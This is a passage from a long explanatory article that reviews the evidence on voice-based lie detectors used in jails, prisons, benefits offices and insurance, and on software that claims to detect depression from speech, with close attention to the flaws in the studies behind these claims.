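Operator skill made little difference. Five phoneticians given only brief instructions on CVSA charts performed about as well as NITV's experts. The LVA instructors could consult each other on every recording and didn't have to follow a fixed procedure.

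### Do laboratory lies count?

Defenders of voice stress analysis can object that volunteers on a university campus have little to lose. A murder suspect might be under far more stress, and a device could detect that stress but miss milder levels. The Florida team anticipated this objection and tried to address it by using social pressure and shocks and measuring the result. The 141% increase they measured shows that the speakers were under stress, but it does not show that they felt what a suspect feels.

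Harnsberger and colleagues reply mainly by pointing to the false positives. If the recordings contained too little stress for LVA to detect, it should have flagged hardly any of them. Instead it flagged about half of the calm and truthful ones, so it was responding to something else. The hit rate could still differ in a police interview, but higher stakes give no reason to expect fewer false alarms, since a truthful suspect may be frightened too.

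Hollien and colleagues also tested the CVSA on recordings of military trainees in a mock interrogation. The trainees were told to lie about parts of their training and faced punishment if caught. Their hearts typically beat 140 to 170 times a minute while they lied, compared with about 50 at rest. The test used 56 "yes" or "no" answers, including truthful ones from laboratory staff with matching background noise.

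| Examiners | Lies flagged | Truths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Florida researchers | 23% | 41% |
| NITV's operators | 19% | 45% |
| Phoneticians | 38% | 49% |

The set was small, and some of the truths came from different people than the lies, so the reversed pattern may not mean much. Still, the operators caught far fewer lies here than in the laboratory, and they should have caught more if the objection were right.

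A harder objection to answer is that the Florida speakers read prepared statements. They didn't have to invent a story or keep it consistent, and Nemesysco says LVA detects the intention behind a lie. The participants in the mock theft did have something to hide, but that study tested only the CVSA. The evidence against LVA is therefore somewhat narrower, although the company has offered no comparable test in which LVA succeeds.

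NITV has complained that unfavourable studies, which it attributes to funding from the polygraph industry, ignored the makers' protocols. The complaint has some merit for the Florida tests of the CVSA, because the examiners judged isolated syllables in random order, whereas in normal use they compare a person's answers with one another. But the examiners in the mock theft did compare answers and were still right only half the time.

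NITV prefers a 2005 study of recorded police examinations. Language Log's *More deceptive statements about Voice Stress Analysis* (2014) calculated an accuracy of about 63% from the study's figures, far below the more than 95% that NITV has advertised. The analysts were often experienced investigators and may have heard enough of the interviews to judge the answers for themselves.

Liberman replied to Science News that LVA is like a microscope, and that the circumstances and the interrogator are crucial. An interrogator can learn things that a device misses, but if success depends on the interrogator, a confession doesn't show that the device contributed anything. The Florida researchers left out the interview for this reason, so their results apply only to the devices.

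### Models trained on lies

Developers can avoid relying on the disputed theories by using machine learning. They collect statements they know to be true or false and train a model to find any difference between them, whether in pitch, pauses or choice of words. Such a model needn't measure stress, so the failures of the CVSA and LVA don't show how well it could work.

Researchers have difficulty finding suitable lies to test. Hirschberg, Benus and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Deceptive from Non-Deceptive Speech*, recorded interviews with 32 people who tried to mislead an interviewer about their abilities. The speakers pressed pedals to mark what they said as true or false, so the labels are reliable, but they were in little danger if their lies failed. The best model was right about 66% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "true".

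Speakers in court recordings have real stakes, but the labels marking who lied are less certain. For *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (2015), Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues collected 121 video clips of defendants and witnesses, and used verdicts and exonerations to decide who had lied. A jury's mistake would produce a wrong label, and a model that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct. Their models reached 60% to 75% accuracy using words and gestures, not the sound of the voice.

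The court collection also has only 56 speakers. The researchers tested each clip on a model trained on all the others, which often included clips of the same person. As in emotion recognition, the model could then recognise the speaker instead of the lie.

Models can also fail in new situations, and the Florida recordings show why. If a developer trained a model only on the calm truths and the lies people told while expecting a shock, the model could score almost perfectly by detecting fear. It would then label people as liars if they told the truth under threat of a shock, and miss the calm lie about a home address. A developer who tested it only on more recordings of the same two kinds would never discover this.

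The language can change too. In Mandarin, changes in pitch distinguish words, and Harnsberger and colleagues warn that a detector might wrongly classify them as signs of stress. A developer who wants to sell a model to insurers would therefore have to test it on new speakers telling lies in their own language, in a situation the training recordings didn't cover, and report how many truthful people it flagged.

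## What happened when voice lie detectors were used on real people?

Police, prisons and benefits offices have used voice lie detectors on people with real reasons to lie, so the objection that laboratory lies carry too little risk does not apply. But establishing who lied is harder outside the laboratory, and few users have tried to do it.

### Drug tests in an Oklahoma jail

*Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) tested the CVSA and LVA on newly arrested people at the Oklahoma County jail by checking their answers about drug use against urine tests. The US National Institute of Justice funded the study. Interviewers asked a random sample of arrestees whether they had recently used any of five drugs, using the CVSA for roughly half of the 319 people who completed the study and LVA for the rest. Two-thirds tested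 positive for at least one drug.

Averaged over the five drugs, sensitivity was 21% for LVA and 8% for the CVSA. Specificity was much higher, at 95% and 90%, mainly because the interviewers flagged few answers, whether truthful or deceptive. Their verdicts were right for 87% of answers with LVA and 83% with the CVSA, while calling every answer truthful would have been right for about 90%.

Those averages give every drug equal weight, although hardly anyone tested positive for opiates. The table instead gives every answer equal weight. It also compares the interviewers' judgments with those of experts who judged the same output. The interviewers had the usual week of training, while the experts trained others to use the products.

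| Device and examiner | Deceptive answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CVSA, interviewers | 20% | 10% |
| CVSA, expert | 19% | 27% |
| LVA, interviewers | 15% | 5% |
| LVA, experts | 4% | 7% |

Damphousse and colleagues tested each drug separately and concluded that neither product beat chance. In the pooled figures, the interviewers did slightly better, flagging lies two to three times as often as truths. But if the devices had produced that advantage, the experts should have had it too, and they flagged truthful answers more often than lies. The interviewers had questioned the arrestees in person, so they may have picked up cues from their manner or answers.

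The examiners also disagreed with each other. The verdicts of interviewers and experts had correlations of 0.16 to 0.52 for the CVSA and 0.11 to 0.35 for LVA, depending on the drug, while the researchers had expected correlations above 0.80. The CVSA expert gave no verdict on about half of the output, citing problems with "over-modulation".

A later study also suggests that people do better than the device. Horvath, Mccloughan and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of Auditors' and Layered Voice Analysis LVA Operators' Judgments of Truth*, used 74 recordings of police questioning, 31 of truthful people and 43 of deceptive ones. Two LVA operators correctly judged 48% of the truthful people and 25% of the deceptive ones, which is worse than guessing unless they left many cases undecided. Three interviewers who only listened to the recordings correctly judged 68% of the truthful people and 71%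 of the deceptive ones. Horvath and colleagues suggest that operators' own judgement may explain the successes others have reported for LVA.

### When people believe the machine works

Drug users in the jail study were less likely to deny recent drug use when interviewed with a voice device, an effect that police might want. Of the 215 users, 14% denied having recently used any drug, compared with 40% of 122 users in an earlier survey of arrestees that followed the same procedure without a device. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect, in which people admit more when they believe a machine would expose a lie, even if it couldn't.

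The comparison is suggestive, but it was not an experiment. The earlier data came from late 2003 and the jail data from 2006, so the arrestees may have differed in other ways. The effect also varied by drug. The share of marijuana users who lied was 33% in the earlier data and 11% in the jail data, while for cocaine users it was 52% and 46%. Maria Hartwig, a psychologist who studies deception at John Jay College, accepts that such devices make people more honest but says the effect is too small to justify using them.

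A device that works because people believe in it can also mislead innocent people into making false admissions. In the jail, a urine test could contradict such an admission, but police questioning a murder suspect often have no similar check.

Walker's *A Guilty Voice* retells the case of Michael Crowe, a teenager whose 12-year-old sister Stephanie died of stab wounds in her bedroom in Escondido, California. Detectives questioned him with a CVSA in the middle of the night. He answered "yes" when they asked whether it was Thursday, and "no" when they asked whether he had taken Stephanie's life. A detective then told him he had failed. A boy whose sister has just died is likely to find the second question more stressful than the first, whether or not he killed her.

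The detectives had told Crowe that the machine was more accurate than a polygraph and could detect lies he wasn't aware of telling. He began to doubt his memory. He finally gave a false confession, saying he guessed he had done it, because he wanted to get out of the room.

Three men later alleged in court that the police had used the device on them for hours until they falsely confessed to the murder. In a 2002 filing related to the case, David Hughes, the executive director of the company that makes the CVSA, stated under oath that "the CVSA is not capable of lie detection." He wrote that examiners should use it only as an investigative device, to measure what he called "brain stress activity". The company still says its customers depend on the CVSA for "truth verification".

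US courts generally exclude CVSA results, but they may still admit a confession that followed a test, without proof that the test works. In 2007 a New Jersey appeals court upheld the use of a man's confession although his lawyers argued that he had confessed only because police told him he had failed. The judges noted that he had signed a consent form, that the police hadn't invented the result, and that prosecutors hadn't tried to use it at trial.

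### Prisoners' complaints in California

In February 2017, Raymond Whitall, a prisoner at Salinas Valley State Prison in California, suffered a concussion and cuts and bruises around his eyes during an encounter with guards. The guards said he hit one of them with his cane and they wrestled him to the ground. Whitall, who has an inner-ear disease that causes vertigo, said that he sensed trouble, faked a vertigo attack and lay still on the floor, and that the guards beat him there.

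The lieutenant who looked into Whitall's complaint found that the injuries didn't fit the guards' story. He also noted that Whitall's arthritis in both arms would have made it hard to swing a cane as they described. A photograph of the guard's hand, which the cane had supposedly reddened, showed no mark.

That September, a certified examiner asked Whitall six questions with the CVSA. He passed the first five. On the sixth, "Did you batter the staff with your cane?", the examiner saw signs of deception and wrote that this "brings his reliability into question". Investigators gave the chart of that one answer more weight than medical records, photographs and the lieutenant's own findings, and closed the inquiry. The consent form had stated that the test was optional and wouldn't affect the inquiry.

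Only Whitall was punished, with four months in solitary confinement. He sued the prison and the guards, and the trial was due to begin in August 2024. It is unclear how the case ended.

Rita Lomio, a lawyer at the Prison Law Office, a civil rights firm, found dozens of cases from 2017 in which Salinas Valley officers had allegedly used the CVSA to close complaints from prisoners with disabilities. Staff tested prisoners who said they had witnessed abuse, but not the accused officers or prisoners who said they had seen nothing. They dismissed a complaint if the prisoner refused the test and, according to Lomio, even if the prisoner passed, so an accurate test would still have protected the officers.

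State inspectors criticised the practice in 2019. They described a prisoner who had supported another man's complaint that a guard had made derogatory remarks about the man's sexual identity. Investigators insisted that the witness take a CVSA test, and he refused. The inspectors wrote that under this approach, a prisoner's statement had no value as evidence until a machine validated it.

The corrections department had by then told prison staff to stop using the CVSA on complaints against officers, but its internal affairs office could still use it until 2023. The department also gave 4,706 tests to job applicants between 2021 and early 2023. After that, it kept the device for investigating possible threats against staff. A spokesperson told the San Francisco Chronicle that the department had never used the CVSA to discredit a prisoner. The department declined to reopen old complaints such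 as Whitall's.

On 16 August 2024, after months of questions from the Chronicle, the department proposed a complete ban. It conceded that scientists broadly agree the evidence doesn't justify using the CVSA, according to a Chronicle article republished by Government Technology. The ban was to follow a 45-day comment period and a public meeting.

The proposal covered only the state's prisons. The Chronicle identified 13 other California law enforcement agencies that still used the CVSA to interview prospective officers. At least three of them had also recently used it in criminal investigations. The Pentagon had stopped using the CVSA in the mid-2000s over doubts about its reliability, but Walker reports that its maker claims more than 2,700 US law enforcement agencies use it.

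Some agencies say they never reject an applicant because of the test result. The test could still be useful to them if nervous applicants admit more, but an honest applicant who "fails" has to trust the recruiter to ignore the result.

The maker, NITV, promotes a 2012 paper as the first peer-reviewed study to support the device. One of the paper's two authors ran NITV's association of voice stress analysts at the time. The paper appeared in an obscure journal published by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice.

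### The British benefits trial

The British government tested Nemesysco's technology, under the name Voice Risk Analysis, before deciding whether to adopt it. Councils and the state employment service used it on phone calls about benefits such as housing benefit and council tax benefit. The trials began in the London borough of Harrow in May 2007 and later expanded to 24 councils.

*Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) describes how the calls worked in four council areas. The software first measured the claimant's voice as they gave harmless details, such as their name and address. The caller then read out scripted questions about income, savings and other circumstances. If the software detected a risk that an answer was untrue, a message flashed on the screen and the caller heard a beep. The caller wasn't allowed to challenge the answer, but at the end put the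 claimant on hold and reviewed the alerts.

The decision also depended on the caller's judgement and on the claimant's behaviour, such as nervous laughter or stalling. A claimant judged high-risk might have to provide documents, take a second call or attend a formal interview. Claimants who hung up had 28 days to send the information or lose their claim.

Staff liked being able to process simple claims faster, but they thought the phone conversation and the script did more than the detector's beeps to make people reveal important information. They considered the beeps unreliable because background noise could set them off and some seemed random. At best, the beeps reminded staff to listen more closely.

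Most of the claimants interviewed didn't realise the software had analysed their voices, although staff read out a message about it at the start of each call. Several said they would have been anxious if they had known. Everyone interviewed had been judged low-risk. The researchers couldn't recruit enough honest claimants whom the software had flagged, or people who had dropped their claims after the call, so the study contains little about the people most likely to have been harmed by mistakes. The councils also usually excluded elderly people and those who reported a learning disability or mental health problem.

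Exile on Moan Street's *Government abandons lie detector tests for catching benefit cheats* (2010), a repost of a Guardian article, gives the results that councils reported:

| Type of call | Trials | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| New claims | 9 | 3 |
| Reviews of existing claims | 12 | 1 |
| Changes in circumstances | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 5 |

The trials cost £2.16 million, and the evaluation drew on 45,000 calls. Even the five successes don't necessarily mean that the software could detect lies, since a council could have benefited just from phoning claimants and asking well-chosen questions. To test whether the software added anything, the council would have needed to make some calls with the same script but random beeps.

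The government dropped the technology in 2010. In its reply to *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011), the Department for Work and Pensions said it couldn't conclude that the software "worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment". A consultant for DigiLog, the British reseller, objected that the department hadn't said the technology didn't work, and that councils were still free to use it. Both points are true, but the department had spent three years and a large sum looking for evidence that the technology worked.

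### Clearspeed and the 97% figure

Voice screening has since returned under a different description. Clearspeed, a San Diego company, offers insurers, banks and governments an automated phone call in which people answer a few yes-or-no questions. Its software rates the "risk" in the sound of each reply, regardless of whether the answer is yes or no.

Clearspeed was formerly called AC Global Risk, according to Craft's business profile *Clearspeed*. Inknowvation's *Company Profile* also lists the two names as one business. Alex Martin, a former US Marine officer, ran AC Global Risk and is now Clearspeed's chief executive.

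In 2018, The Intercept reported that AC Global Risk was proposing to screen refugees and visa applicants with ten-minute automated interviews. Martin claimed they were more than 97% accurate. Several experts who reviewed the company's public material for the article called its claims "bogus" or used harsher words. Björn Schuller, a leading researcher in speech emotion recognition and co-founder of a voice analytics company, said that nobody could detect lying from the voice with more than 70% accuracy, which is about how well an average person does.

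Alexander Todorov, a psychologist at Princeton, thought it plausible that the software was detecting real changes in the voice, but asked how clearly those changes could identify the people the company called risky. None of these critics had tested the product. The company had published no evidence that would have let them judge it, and it didn't answer The Intercept's questions.

Clearspeed still advertises an accuracy above 97% on its *About us* page, and attributes the figure to US Special Operations Command, its first major defence client. In 2018 the company screened 715 Afghan commando recruits in 20 hours to find people who might attack the American troops training them. Clearspeed reports that it flagged everyone the existing checks had identified as a risk, as well as eight recruits who were later confirmed as high-risk and three who deserted after learning they had been flagged.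 It claims that there were "no false negatives", meaning that it missed nobody.

Clearspeed could know that only if it knew the truth about every recruit it cleared, and it doesn't explain how anyone established this. Matching the existing checks isn't enough, since Clearspeed was hired because those checks missed people. The three deserters are weak evidence too, because an innocent recruit might also run if the army suspected him of being an infiltrator.

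The 97% accuracy figure would be hard to interpret even if it were correct. If 20 of the 715 recruits were dangerous, a program that cleared everyone would be 97% accurate and miss all 20. To make the figure interpretable, Clearspeed would need to publish how many recruits it flagged, how many of those turned out to be harmless, and who made that judgment.

### Risk instead of lies

Clearspeed rejects comparisons with older lie detectors. In *How Clearspeed differs from the polygraph*, Ng-See-Quan (2025) writes for the company that its software doesn't look for stress caused by lying, as polygraphs and voice stress analysis do, and "does not measure truthfulness, detect deception, or understand intent". The software looks for vocal characteristics that the company says are linked to risk and are the same in every language, sex and age group. It gives a rating from low to high, which the company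 says clients should use only to decide who needs a closer look.

Some of these differences are real. A client who sends flagged cases for review does less harm than one who treats a flag as proof, and the CVSA's failures in the laboratory don't show that Clearspeed's product fails.

But the proposed mechanism is similar. According to Clearspeed's *Technology* page, the brain reacts when someone answers a question that matters, and this causes involuntary changes in the voice. Questions about a claim also matter to an honest claimant who badly needs the money or fears being accused of fraud. Clearspeed has to show that its software can tell this person from a fraudster.

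Replacing "deception" with "risk" also makes mistakes harder to identify. If an insurer investigates a flagged claim and finds nothing wrong, the software may have made an error, but Clearspeed could still say that it correctly rated the claim as risky. An accuracy figure makes sense only if Clearspeed specifies in advance what counts as a wrong rating.

Clearspeed's descriptions of its product also contradict each other. The company states in one version of its *Frequently asked questions* that AI plays no part in scoring decisions, and in another that it uses "modern AI models for scoring responses". It denies that it detects deception, but the index to its website advertises a drug-screening service that will "flag deception and elevated risk".

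Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the accuracy of Clearspeed's product. Clearspeed says use and feedback by governments and companies have validated its model. However, clients mostly investigate the people the software flags and let the others through. If a fraudster passes and the insurer pays the claim, nobody may ever find out, so the feedback will make the software look better than it is.

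### How much of Allianz's £92.6 million came from the voice?

Clearspeed's best-known commercial client is the insurer Allianz UK. Allianz UK (2025) announced in September that it had detected more than 15,800 frauds worth £92.6 million in the first half of the year, up 34% on the same period in 2024. The total covers personal, commercial and specialty insurance, and includes fraud by "ghost brokers", criminals who sell fake or invalid policies. Allianz credited voice analysis, machine learning and closer work with brokers, but did not say what share of the frauds voice screening had found.

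Matt Cox, Allianz's chief claims officer, said at a London conference in January 2026 that other methods would eventually have caught some of the fraud Allianz identified through Clearspeed, but that the company would never have found "a large proportion" of it (Curtis, 2026, *Chief claims officer lifts the lid on how Allianz caught £93m*). He didn't give a figure for either part.

US congressman Pat Harrigan has nevertheless used the total to argue for wider use of the software. In Fox Business' *Marine veteran turns Iraq War lessons into fraud-fighting tech*, he suggests that if such tools can help Allianz find nearly $100 million in fraud, they could do much more for the American public, for instance by vetting visa applicants.

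The rise in detected fraud isn't good evidence for the tool either. Allianz's personal insurance business had already reported a 29% increase in fraud prevention for 2023 when it announced its partnership with Clearspeed in April 2024, according to FF News. The rise also didn't last. Insurance Age's *Allianz UK prevents almost £174m in fraud in 2025 record* gives totals of nearly £174 million for 2025 and £157 million for 2024. Subtracting the first half of each year leaves about £81 million for the second half of 2025, compared with £88 million a year earlier. If Allianz counted fraud the same way throughout, detected fraud fell by about 8% while it was using Clearspeed.

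Clearspeed itself has given more specific figures. In an award entry published by Insurance Times, the company claimed a 200% increase in fraud referrals at Allianz and said that customers had immediately withdrawn 12% of claims. Clearspeed's page *Establishing trust is one of the defining challenges of our time* describes the same 200% as an increase in "fraud findings". Tripling the number of proven frauds would be impressive, but a referral is only a suspicion, and an insurer could triple its referrals by picking extra claims at random.

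The withdrawn claims are also hard to interpret. Cox thinks people drop out because they recognise that Allianz has made fraud difficult. If he is right, the bogus pipeline effect could explain the saving, and a recorded voice asking the same questions might work as well without any software analysing the answers. But some honest people may also abandon a small claim when a machine starts questioning them. A Clearspeed representative told FF News that declining the questionnaire may itself indicate attempted fraud, so customers who dislike voice analysis can't refuse it without risking suspicion.

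Cox also said that customers had complained about the tool in only 0.1% of claims. This suggests that few people mind the call enough to complain, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right, because a customer whose claim takes longer may not know that the sound of a "no" caused the delay. Claims staff can't easily spot mistakes either. Cox recalled telling them, "you don't know how it works, but you need to trust it."

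Allianz could measure what the voice analysis adds by using a lottery, like the one that would test iOCO's hiring claims. Every caller would answer the same questions, but the software would flag claims from a random half of the callers and the lottery would flag claims from the other half. Investigators would then check the flagged claims without knowing which half they came from. If they found no more fraud among the software's picks than among the lottery's, the voice ratings would add nothing, even if the questions had deterred many people. Investigators would also need to check a sample of the cleared claims to learn how much fraud the software missed.

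Clearspeed is growing without such a test. It has raised $110 million, and its insurance clients also include RSA and 1st Central. In 2024, it announced a collaboration with Deloitte's US government practice to offer the technology to federal agencies. It spent about $272,500 on federal lobbying in 2025. According to Fox Business, it has been talking to policymakers about using the software against benefits fraud. The British government had tried voice analysis for the same purpose and given it up.

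## Can speech reveal depression or other mental illness?

Speech carries some information about depression. In the largest studies, software detected depression, as measured by a questionnaire, with a sensitivity and specificity of just over 70%. Smaller studies sometimes report more than 90%, but many have flaws that can inflate the result.

### How depression affects speech

Depression often slows thinking and movement, which can affect speech because a speaker has to find each word and then coordinate the lungs, larynx and tongue to say it. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) lists slower speech, longer and more frequent pauses, and more hesitation among the signs of a depressive episode. *Speech and Voice Quality as Digital Biomarkers in Depression* (Briganti and Lechien, 2025), a review of 12 studies, found that depressed people also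 tended to speak at a lower pitch. Clinicians often describe their speech as monotone.

None of these signs is unique to depression. The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026) links speech rate and pauses to stress and dementia as well. The man who answered his bank in a flat tone with long pauses could be depressed, but he could also be tired or looking for his card.

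Detecting depression differs from recognising an emotion because an emotion may last a few seconds, whereas the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, covers sleep, appetite, energy and other symptoms over the past two weeks. A severely depressed person can laugh during a call, and someone who has just had bad news can sound miserable without being depressed. The software therefore has to find something in the voice that persists through changes of mood and topic. If it succeeds, two recordings of the same person made a few minutes apart should get similar scores.

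The questionnaire has one advantage over most of the labels used in emotion recognition, because it comes from the speaker and not from listeners.

### 25 seconds of speech from 14,898 adults

Mazur and colleagues tested software from Kintsugi, a Californian company. They recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants completed the PHQ-9 and then answered the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds on their own phone or computer. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, most failed the eligibility checks or sent unusable audio, which left 14,898. The researchers trained the software on 10,442 of them and evaluated it on the other 4,456.

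The software gives each recording a score between 0 and 1. It reports signs of depression above 0.5631 and no signs below 0.4449. For scores in between, it gives no result and recommends further evaluation. At the usual PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, its sensitivity was 71.3% and its specificity 73.5%.

Those rates exclude the 920 people, about 20%, who got no result because their scores fell in the middle. Based on a calculation from the published figures, the software gave the right answer for about 58% of all 4,456 people, the wrong answer for 22%, and no answer for the rest. Withholding a result makes sense if a clinician then assesses the patient. The researchers also chose the two cut-offs to keep errors low, and they don't report testing them on a separate group. If they used the evaluation group to choose the cut-offs, the rates slightly overstate the software's accuracy.

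Many of the people the software misclassified were not borderline cases. In a supplement, Mazur and colleagues report that half the depressed people it missed scored 13 or more on the PHQ-9. The people it wrongly flagged as depressed scored 6.1 on average, a score that usually counts as mild symptoms. The software also missed a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women.

Just over 45% of participants scored above 10, far more than in the general population. This affects how many flags would be correct in an ordinary clinic. Depressed people may have been more eager to join a study about depression. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned part of it.

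The PHQ-9 also misclassifies some people. Mazur and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of 88% for it. If the software's errors were unrelated to the questionnaire's, the software would have a sensitivity of about 66% and a specificity of about 68% when measured against a clinician's diagnosis of depression. The errors may well be related, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Kintsugi says its software is useful because doctors rarely ask patients the nine questions. By some estimates, they screen fewer than 4% of primary care patients, and software that listens during an appointment takes no extra time. Its advantage here is convenience, since the questionnaire is more accurate. Software might also detect depression in people who hide it. But if people hide their symptoms on the questionnaire, the training data labels their voices as healthy, and the model learns from those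 labels. To show that its software can find these people, a developer would have to compare the software's results with careful interviews by clinicians.

### How much comes from the words?

Kintsugi's former machine-learning team described a later model in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026). They asked people to talk about subjects such as a favourite holiday, sport or actor, which reveal less about a person's mood than answers to "How was your day?" They trained the model on 23,743 people and tested it on 5,353 others, without leaving out uncertain cases.

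The table shows how several versions performed. Each figure is the level at which sensitivity and specificity are equal, averaged over different cut-offs on the questionnaire. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the model used | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, with ordinary training | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| Transcript only | 68.3% | 67.2% |
| Sound, trained to score two clips of one person alike | 69.7% | 69.6% |
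| Sound and transcript | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| Sound, partly trained to imitate a text model | 71.1% | 70.7% |

The transcript alone was about as useful as the sound alone. Kintsugi wanted to benefit from the words but, for privacy reasons, didn't want to transcribe patients' speech. The team therefore trained part of the final model to reproduce, from a recording alone, the numbers that a language model calculates from the transcript. The final model takes in only sound, and the paper describes it as operating exclusively on the acoustic properties of speech, but the team trained it to recover information about the words.

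Abramenko and colleagues measured what the voice contributes without the words by cloning the voices from 590 test recordings and having every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. Sensitivity and specificity fell from 70.3% to 61.9%, so the model lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing. A passage from *1984* gave almost the same result.

The voice might contribute more than this suggests, because cloning may remove a speaker's own pauses and hesitations, and the team hadn't trained the model on synthetic speech. It might also contribute less, because a cloned voice still reveals a person's sex and approximate age. Depression is more common among women and young adults, so a model could do better than guessing with that information alone.

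The model produces separate scores for depression and anxiety, but their correlation is 0.999. The questionnaire scores have a correlation of 0.85, because many people have both conditions. The software therefore can't distinguish a mainly anxious person from a mainly depressed one. Abramenko and colleagues don't know why its two scores are so similar. Six months earlier, Kintsugi's chief executive, Grace Chang, had told advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, that acoustic biomarkers capture physiological differences between conditions. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) summarises that meeting.

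### Why smaller studies report higher accuracy

Briganti and Lechien report accuracies of 78% to 96.5% for detecting depression. The 12 studies they reviewed include 16,872 participants, but 14,898 of these come from Mazur and colleagues' study. The other 11 studies averaged about 180 participants each. Two of them used the same collection of 189 interviews, so the total counts those people twice. One of these two reported the 96.5% accuracy, and the other reported 81.6%. Another study with an accuracy above 96% had 104 participants divided among five groups, the largest with 25 people. Briganti and Lechien judged six of the 12 studies to be at high risk of bias. They included Mazur and colleagues' study because it recruited through social media and relied on a questionnaire that participants filled in themselves.

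*AI may be able to detect depression from your Whatsapp voice notes* (Byford, 2026) describes a Brazilian study of WhatsApp voice messages from January 2026. The researchers trained seven models on 86 people and tested them on 74 others, so the results can depend heavily on a few people. When people described their week, the best model classified 91.9% of women and 75% of men correctly. When they counted to ten, it classified 82% of women and 78% of men correctly. Press coverage that contrasts 91% for women with 78% for men therefore compares results from two different tasks.

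The test included only 38 women, so 91.9% means about three mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 97%. Reporting the best of seven models also makes a lucky result more likely. The training data included only eight depressed men, which may explain the weaker results for men.

Another problem with the training recordings was that the depressed patients had sent their messages to their doctor's office while they had symptoms, whereas the healthy volunteers picked routine messages of their own. A model could learn the difference between talking to a doctor and talking to a friend. Everyone did the same tasks in the test, so the mismatch can't easily explain the high score.

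Many studies lack such a safeguard. If patients record in a hospital room and volunteers record at home, a model can tell the two groups apart by the echo or the microphone. Patients may also take medication that affects their speech. A study that compares patients under treatment with healthy volunteers also leaves out many of the people a family doctor finds hardest to classify, such as those who are grieving, exhausted or mildly depressed.

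*The Illusion of Detection*, by Sha, Qualter and colleagues, examined the 25 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis from the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. The studies reported accuracies from 54% to 99%, and half were 83% or higher. But 20 of the 25 used the same 189 interviews, known as DAIC-WOZ, whose participants included many army veterans. Dozens of models can do well on one small collection by exploiting its peculiarities, and combining their results doesn't make them independent evidence.

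Sha and colleagues found that 12 of the studies had used the same speakers in both training and test data, or were at high risk of having done so. This mistake is more serious here than with actors' speech, because every clip of a person has the same label, so a model can label a test clip correctly just by recognising the voice.

They demonstrated this with a simple program that gives each recording the label of the most similar recordings in its training data. When the training and test data had no speakers in common, the program identified 42% of depressed people. When the same speakers appeared in both, it identified 60%, with no loss of specificity. Accuracy also depended on how the data happened to be divided. It ranged from 50% to 76% over 50 random divisions, yet only one of the 25 studies had averaged its results over several runs.

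Shared speakers probably don't explain all the high scores, though. Sha and colleagues give direct evidence for eight of the 12 suspect studies, but for the other four they rely on signs such as suspiciously similar training curves. By their figures, the suspect studies have an average Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1) of 0.57, compared with 0.56 for the other 13. If shared speakers were the main cause, the suspect studies should have done clearly better. Small samples, lucky runs and the reuse of one collection affect both groups.

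### Interviewers and real calls

An interviewer's questions can also indicate whether a participant is depressed. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, participants talked to an animated character controlled by a person in another room. Suppose the interviewer asks people who mention a diagnosis more questions about their treatment. A model given both sides of the conversation can learn to treat those questions as a sign of depression. Even a model given only the participant's side may rely on answers about therapists and medication. It would then do much worse on a call about a bank transfer.

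This complicates *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025), a stronger test than most because it used real calls and withheld the answers. The 2,007 phone calls were between members of US health plans and case managers, who had asked the depression questions aloud. Staff removed the questionnaire from each call, and Ellipsis Health, which made the software, then analysed 671 of the calls without knowing the scores.

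For two randomly chosen people, one who scored above a questionnaire cut-off and one who scored below it, the software ranked the first person higher 79% to 83% of the time, depending on the cut-off. The figure for Abramenko and colleagues' final model was 79%. Ellipsis Health's estimates were off by an average of four points on a scale from 0 to 24. Given how widely the scores varied, always guessing the average score would have been off by about five points.

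These results come from software that analysed words and sound together, and the transcripts it used included the case manager's words. A question such as "Are you still seeing your therapist?" reveals a lot about the person being asked. Karlin and colleagues removed the questionnaire, but a case manager who knows someone's history can hint at the answer at any point in a call.

### A search that found almost nothing

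Sha and colleagues also trained their own models on recordings from the Bridge2AI project, whose participants had attended specialist clinics in North America. About 100 of the roughly 770 who completed the PHQ-9 scored 10 or more. Across repeated runs, with different speakers for training and testing, the best model for depression had a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 59%. These add up to 108%, only slightly better than the 100% expected from guessing. The researchers report finding no reliable evidence that audio reveals mental disorders.

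Their search was limited. They had no access to the original recordings and worked from measurements others had extracted. They used fairly simple models and reported results mainly for people reading a set passage about rainbows. Many participants had come to the clinics with neurological or voice disorders, which can hide the effects of depression on speech.

Their result is compatible with the experiment on cloned voices. When every speaker reads the same words, even a model trained on more than 23,000 people reached only about 62%. A few hundred people may be too few to detect such a weak effect. Anyone who claims 95% accuracy from the sound alone has to explain why these larger or more careful studies found so much less.

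### The "clinical grade" stress test

The insurer Cigna offered an online tool called the StressWaves Test. A user chose a question and answered it aloud for at least a minute. The software analysed the sound and the words, rated the person's stress as low, moderate or high, and gave a score. Cigna described the test as "clinical grade" and presented it as suitable for regular check-ins.

Yawer, Liss and Berisha knew of no published evidence for this, so they tested the tool at Arizona State University (*Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress*, 2023). Sixty people took the voice test twice within ten minutes, in a quiet room with the same type of headset, and didn't see their scores. They also completed the Perceived Stress Scale, an established ten-question survey, before or after the voice test.

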